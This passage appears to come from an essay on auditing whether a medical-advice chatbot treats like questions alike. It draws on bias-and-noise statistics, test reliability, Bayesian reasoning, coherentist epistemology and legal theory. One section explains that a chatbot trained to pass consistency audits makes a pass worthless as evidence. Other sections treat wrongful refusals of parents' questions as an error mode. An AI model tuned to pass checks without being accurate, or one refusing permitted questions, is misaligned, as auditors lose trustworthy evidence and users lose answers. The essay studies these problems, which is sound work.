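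It may be hard to tell which pairs are borderline because, as Marmor points out, where the borderline cases begin is also vague. The company has an incentive to claim that every split pair is borderline, and its claim will often be plausible. Rewording may change only verdicts on which the model was nearly undecided, as in Fluri and colleagues' tests, and a careful person may well be undecided about the same questions. The auditor could ask a panel that hasn't seen the chatbot's verdicts whether the rule permits both replies.

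The company can also reduce the number of these cases. Marmor describes a principle of criminal law under which courts treat an act as lawful unless it falls well within the definition of an offence. The company could similarly tell its chatbot to refer the user to a doctor when in doubt. Most borderline questions would then have one right verdict, so giving two of them different verdicts would again be an error. Marmor warns that a margin of safety like this cannot remove all vagueness, because people can still disagree about which cases are doubtful.

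### Noise, bias and reliability

Statisticians have a more general way to separate the errors that a consistency audit can detect from those it cannot. Suppose that someone measures the same quantity many times. Her bias is the difference between her average result and the true value, and her noise is the standard deviation of the results around their own average. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the following equation in *Noise*:

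mean squared error = bias² + noise².

The mean squared error equals the variance plus the squared bias because each error is the sum of two parts, the difference between the result and the average result and the difference between the average result and the truth. Squaring the sum gives the two squares plus a product, and the product averages to zero.

The equation also applies to yes-or-no verdicts if we score "answer" as 1 and "refuse" as 0. The earlier chatbot, which answers a question 90% of the time at random, has a noise² of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If it should answer, its bias is −0.1 and its error rate is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. If it should refuse, its bias is 0.9 and its error rate is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. In either case, two independent replies differ 18% of the time, so d/2 is 0.09. For replies like these, d/2 equals noise², so the audit gives no information about bias.

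When verdicts are numbers, such as insurance premiums, averaging several independent judgments makes them more accurate, because it reduces noise without changing the bias. When verdicts are yes or no, taking the most frequent one can make them less accurate. Suppose a chatbot ought to answer a question but does so only 40% of the time. Its error rate is 60%, made up of a bias² of 0.36 and a noise² of 0.24. If the company makes it consistent by always using its more frequent verdict, it will refuse every time, which eliminates the noise but raises the error rate to 100%.

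Psychologists use a related limit when they assess tests. In classical test theory, a score X is the sum of a stable part T, which is the average a person would get over many repetitions, and a random error. The test's reliability is the share of the variation in X that comes from T. Its validity is the correlation between X and whatever the test is meant to predict, Y. Because the random error has nothing to do with Y,

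correlation(X, Y) = correlation(T, Y) × √reliability ≤ √reliability.

Suppose a chatbot rates the medical risk in questions from 1 to 10, and the ratings from two separate runs have a correlation of 0.64. If we take that as its reliability, the correlation between its ratings and the true risks cannot exceed √0.64, or 0.8. Perfect reliability would raise this maximum to 1 but would not raise the minimum. The position-biased judges in *Reliability without Validity* had a reliability of 0.95, so this limit would allow them a validity of up to 0.97. Ratings can also have a high correlation with the true risks despite a constant bias. If the chatbot rated every risk exactly three points too high, the correlation would still be perfect.

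### How anchor cases extend assurance

The auditor needs anchor cases, which are questions where experts have checked the chatbot's verdict, to get a useful upper limit on errors. Suppose that 1,000 questions fall into ten groups of 100 like questions, and that the chatbot treats each group uniformly. If experts check one verdict in each group and find all ten right, the other 990 are also right, provided the grouping is correct. The method still works if the chatbot is slightly inconsistent. If 30 questions get a different verdict from their group's anchor case, those 30 are wrong and the rest are right, so the error rate is exactly 3%.

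Most of this assurance comes from the grouping. Without it, ten correct verdicts on randomly chosen questions would let her be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 26%, because a chatbot that is wrong 26% of the time has a 5% chance of getting ten in a row right. To bring the limit down to 1%, she would need about 300 correct verdicts in a row.

An auditor cannot sort all 1,000 questions correctly without something close to a settled account of relevance. If she ignores only the differences already agreed to be irrelevant, she can group questions that differ in spelling. But she has to separate questions that differ in the child's age, the length of treatment or the speaker's profession, unless somebody has decided whether those features are relevant. She might end up with 400 small groups and need 400 anchor cases. The fewer judgments of relevance she relies on, the more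 verdicts she has to check, and if every question is its own group, the anchor cases are a complete answer key.

Large groups also magnify mistakes. Suppose she puts 50 questions from nurses into a group whose anchor case is a parent's question, which the chatbot rightly refuses. If the rule permits answers to nurses and the chatbot refuses the nurses too, she will count 50 wrong verdicts as right. The experts may also be mistaken, and each of their mistakes affects 100 questions. If each of their ten verdicts has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. She can reduce this risk by checking several questions in each group, preferably ones that differ a lot in wording and circumstances. If the chatbot treats the whole group alike but the experts do not, the grouping is probably wrong.

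### Passing as evidence

An auditor with few anchor cases can still treat a pass as evidence that the chatbot applies the right criterion. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a chatbot with a wrong criterion would pass as well. Suppose that before the audit she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the criterion is right. A chatbot with the right criterion would pass with probability 0.9, since it might still apply it unsteadily, and one with a wrong criterion would pass with probability 0.6. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the criterion is right after a pass is

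(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39.

The pass has made her somewhat more confident that the criterion is right, but it is still probably wrong. A failure would have changed her opinion more, lowering the probability that the criterion is right to 0.03/0.31, or about 0.10.

Now suppose that the developer trained the chatbot to pass audits of this kind, so that it would pass with probability 0.9 whichever criterion it had learned. The calculation becomes

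(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.27 / 0.90 = 0.3.

If the developer has trained the chatbot on the differences the audit tests, a pass is no longer evidence that the chatbot's criterion is right, although the chatbot may be more consistent than before. The auditor can still get some evidence by testing differences the developer didn't train on, if a chatbot with a wrong criterion is more likely to fail on those.

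She can also add tests that wrong criteria seldom pass. If a positive control reduced the pass rate for wrong criteria from 0.6 to 0.2 and left the rate for right criteria at 0.9, a pass would raise her confidence from 0.3 to 0.66. Repeating the original audit is much less useful, because the results of repeated spelling audits aren't independent. Five independent passes at the original rates would raise her confidence to about 0.76, but a chatbot that ignores sedatives can pass the first spelling audit and will then almost certainly pass the other four for the same reason.

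All these numbers are invented, and in practice the pass rate for wrong criteria is hard to estimate. An auditor could estimate it by training some models on wrong criteria and seeing how many pass. The accuracy of her estimate would depend on how well she guessed which mistakes real chatbots make.

### Coherence and independent witnesses

Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how it fits with other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes the objection that for any coherent system of beliefs, there may be an equally coherent one that contradicts it. If coherence were enough, both would be justified. The same objection applies to audits, since the chatbot that reverses every right verdict still passes.

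Peter Klein and Ted Warfield made a different objection in 1994, using a detective story recounted in Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002). A detective has good evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, including several witnesses who saw him do it. But another credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then discovers that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom this witness probably saw. Her beliefs now fit together better, but they are less likely to all be true, because she has added one that could be false. If the original beliefs had a 50% chance of all being true, and the twin's existence were 90% likely given those beliefs, the enlarged set would have a 45% chance.

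Trenton Merricks replied in *On Behalf of the Coherentist* that the important question is whether a particular belief is less likely to be true as part of the more coherent set. The belief that Dunnit did it becomes more likely once the detective knows about the twin. In *Coherence and truth conducive justification* (1999), Charles Cross argued that Klein and Warfield's result does not count against the theory of Laurence BonJour, one of the coherentists they had criticised.

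Merricks's question is the better one for an auditor. However consistent a chatbot is, it is less likely to judge all of 500 questions correctly than all of 5, but nobody needs every verdict to be correct. A parent wants to know whether the verdict on her question is correct, and the company wants to know what share of verdicts are wrong.

Olsson thought that much of the debate had overlooked where beliefs come from. A good novel may be more coherent than reality and still be untrue. He therefore argued that philosophers should ask about the coherence of propositions that somebody actually believes, not of any set of propositions. Even then, he concluded that coherence leads to truth at best "in a very weak sense". Training a chatbot to be consistent is somewhat like writing a novel, because a novelist revises the plot until its parts fit, whether or not the events happened.

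#### Why independence matters

Coherence is much better evidence when it comes from independent sources. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the example of unreliable witnesses who separately tell the same story. False stories can differ in many ways, so the witnesses are very unlikely to have all made up the same one.

Suppose one of 100 equally likely suspects committed a crime. A poor witness names the culprit 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. The table shows how likely the person named is to be guilty.

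| Witnesses | After one report | After two that agree | After three that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor but independent | 10% | 55% | 93% |
| Poor, and the later ones repeat the first | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Independent, but all guess at random | 1% | 1% | 1% |

BonJour drew a stronger conclusion from Lewis's example than Lewis did. He thought that if independent witnesses agreed closely enough, their agreement would support the story even if no single report had any credibility. The last row shows why this seems wrong. If a witness is as likely to name a suspect who is innocent as one who is guilty, her report does not change the probability of guilt. The probabilities of independent witnesses' reports multiply, so several such reports together are also equally likely whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. Agreement therefore adds support only when the individual reports already have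 some credibility. Michael Huemer published an argument of this kind in 1997, and Olsson proved a more general result.

Huemer later changed his mind. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he points out that the argument depends on a particular definition of independence, which requires that one witness's report not affect the probability of another's once we fix whether the story is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, under his preferred definitions of independence and of a report's lacking credibility, agreement among witnesses can support a story that no single report supports on its own. It adds that the original definitions are much better established.

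Under either set of definitions, a chatbot's agreement with itself is weak evidence that its verdicts are right. Suppose it is right about 80% of questions like A, and that either verdict was equally likely to be right beforehand. If its verdicts on A and B were independent given the truth, their agreement would raise the probability that both were right to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. But the same model gave both verdicts. If it is perfectly consistent, its first verdict guarantees the second, and the probability stays at 80%. So the more consistent a chatbot is, the less its verdict on B supports its verdict on A. Agreement from a pharmacist who hadn't seen the chatbot's verdict would add more support, as would agreement from a second model whose errors were not too similar. Shared errors can make agreement much weaker evidence, as with the nine judges whose votes were worth about two independent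 ones.

Anchor cases play the same role in an audit as initial credibility does in Lewis's theory. Once experts have verified a few verdicts, we have a reason to trust other verdicts that are consistent with them.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and later Olsson, proved that no measure of coherence based only on the probabilities of what sources report guarantees that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, even when the sources are independent and equally reliable. These theorems do not apply directly to inconsistency rates, which compare the verdicts of one system. But they are a reason to doubt that a more sophisticated consistency score would make a passed audit proof of accuracy.

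### What consistency is worth apart from correctness

Consistency may be valuable even when it is weak evidence of correctness. Users can predict what a consistent chatbot will do, and a company can correct it more easily. If a chatbot wrongly refuses all 100 questions in a group, one successful complaint reveals the whole problem. If it wrongly refuses 10 of the 100 at random, a reviewer who finds one mistake doesn't know where the other nine are. But the first chatbot has harmed more people by the time somebody complains, so this advantage depends on how quickly the company investigates and whether users can recognise a wrong refusal.

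Marmor examined two such benefits for courts. One is protection against favouritism. If one robber gets twelve years and a similar robber gets ten, the first may reasonably suspect that the judge was prejudiced against him, even if both sentences were permissible. Uniform sentences would remove that suspicion. But Marmor thinks this is a fairly weak reason for consistency, because courts have other safeguards, such as published reasons and appeals. A prejudiced judge could also find some difference between the cases, since judges have an "almost unlimited" ability to do so.

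The other benefit is predictability. Marmor thinks people should be able to predict their taxes so that they can plan their affairs, but he sees no similar reason to help criminals predict their exact sentences. More predictable courts are also more rigid. When the reasons leave a choice open, deciding similar cases differently lets courts discover which decision works better and respond to populations with different needs. He therefore concludes that treating like cases alike is not always desirable, though he calls his argument "very inconclusive".

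Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, takes a much more favourable view of uniformity, although he agrees that the maxim about like cases is almost empty. He thinks precedent matters most when it makes courts ignore relevant differences. He cites Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court, who dissented when the Court struck down a ban on contraception but later accepted that decision as a precedent in the abortion case *Roe v. Wade*. Contraception and abortion plainly differ, but Stewart treated them alike. Schauer compares this with a pass/fail course, in which excellent and barely adequate students get the same grade.

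He thinks such a practice can make the law more stable and predictable, constrain judges, and help a court whose members disagree produce a coherent body of decisions. On this account, courts create the likeness between cases more than they discover it. A company could likewise accept that the nurse's training is relevant and still tell the chatbot to ignore it, because the chatbot can't verify what she says and a simple rule is easier to follow.

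Schauer would sometimes have courts treat different cases alike, while Marmor would sometimes let them treat like cases differently. They disagree partly because they chose different examples. Schauer discussed a court whose judges hold conflicting views and change over time. Marmor discussed decisions that the reasons didn't settle, where neither outcome would be a mistake.

Marmor's objections to uniformity seem weaker for a chatbot than for a court. A parent who gets a refusal usually has no appeal and no detailed ruling to read, so the safeguards Marmor prefers are missing. His point about experiments is stronger for a chatbot, because a company could give two policies to randomly chosen users and compare the results, probably far sooner than a court could assess the effects of a ruling. But he also says that such experiments are pointless unless somebody monitors their effects. Refusing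 people who spell badly isn't an experiment of this kind, and an auditor can tell the difference by asking the company for its plan.

#### The same mistake everywhere

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman doubt that inconsistency in itself wrongs anybody, at least in hiring and lending. They argue that a program that treats applicants differently when they are alike with respect to its purpose serves its owner's aims less well than it could. That may frustrate an applicant, but in their view employers and lenders owe nobody a general duty to pursue their own aims efficiently. Someone may still have a complaint if the employer promised to use certain criteria, or used race or sex as a reason. Creel and Hellman also point out that if a program wrongly rejects one applicant, treating likes alike means rejecting similar applicants too.

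Their main concern is what happens when a single program replaces thousands of human decision-makers. If one manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces, a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere. If every employer uses a program that applies the same rule, she has nowhere else to apply. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject one in ten suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five reject only one suitable applicant in 100,000. If they use the same program, all five reject one in ten. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, and an audit of the shared program would not reveal the difference.

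Using different programs may not be enough, because models trained on the same data can learn the same accidental patterns. Creel and Hellman describe a system that seemed to recognise pneumonia in lung scans but had learned to detect the word "PORTABLE". Portable scanners stamped this word on their images, and patients scanned on the way to hospital were more likely to have pneumonia. They also cite image classifiers that were trained on the same photographs and relied on similar background clues.

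One proposal is to make exclusion less systematic, partly by adding randomness to the decisions. Some employers might then consider a job applicant whom every program would otherwise misjudge. But the randomness would also raise the inconsistency rate, so an auditor with a strict tolerance might fail a system that employers had deliberately made less uniform. The proposal is less attractive for medical advice. A parent wrongly refused an answer by one chatbot would benefit if another answered. But a child who takes a sedative could be harmed if one chatbot randomly told the parent that melatonin was safe.
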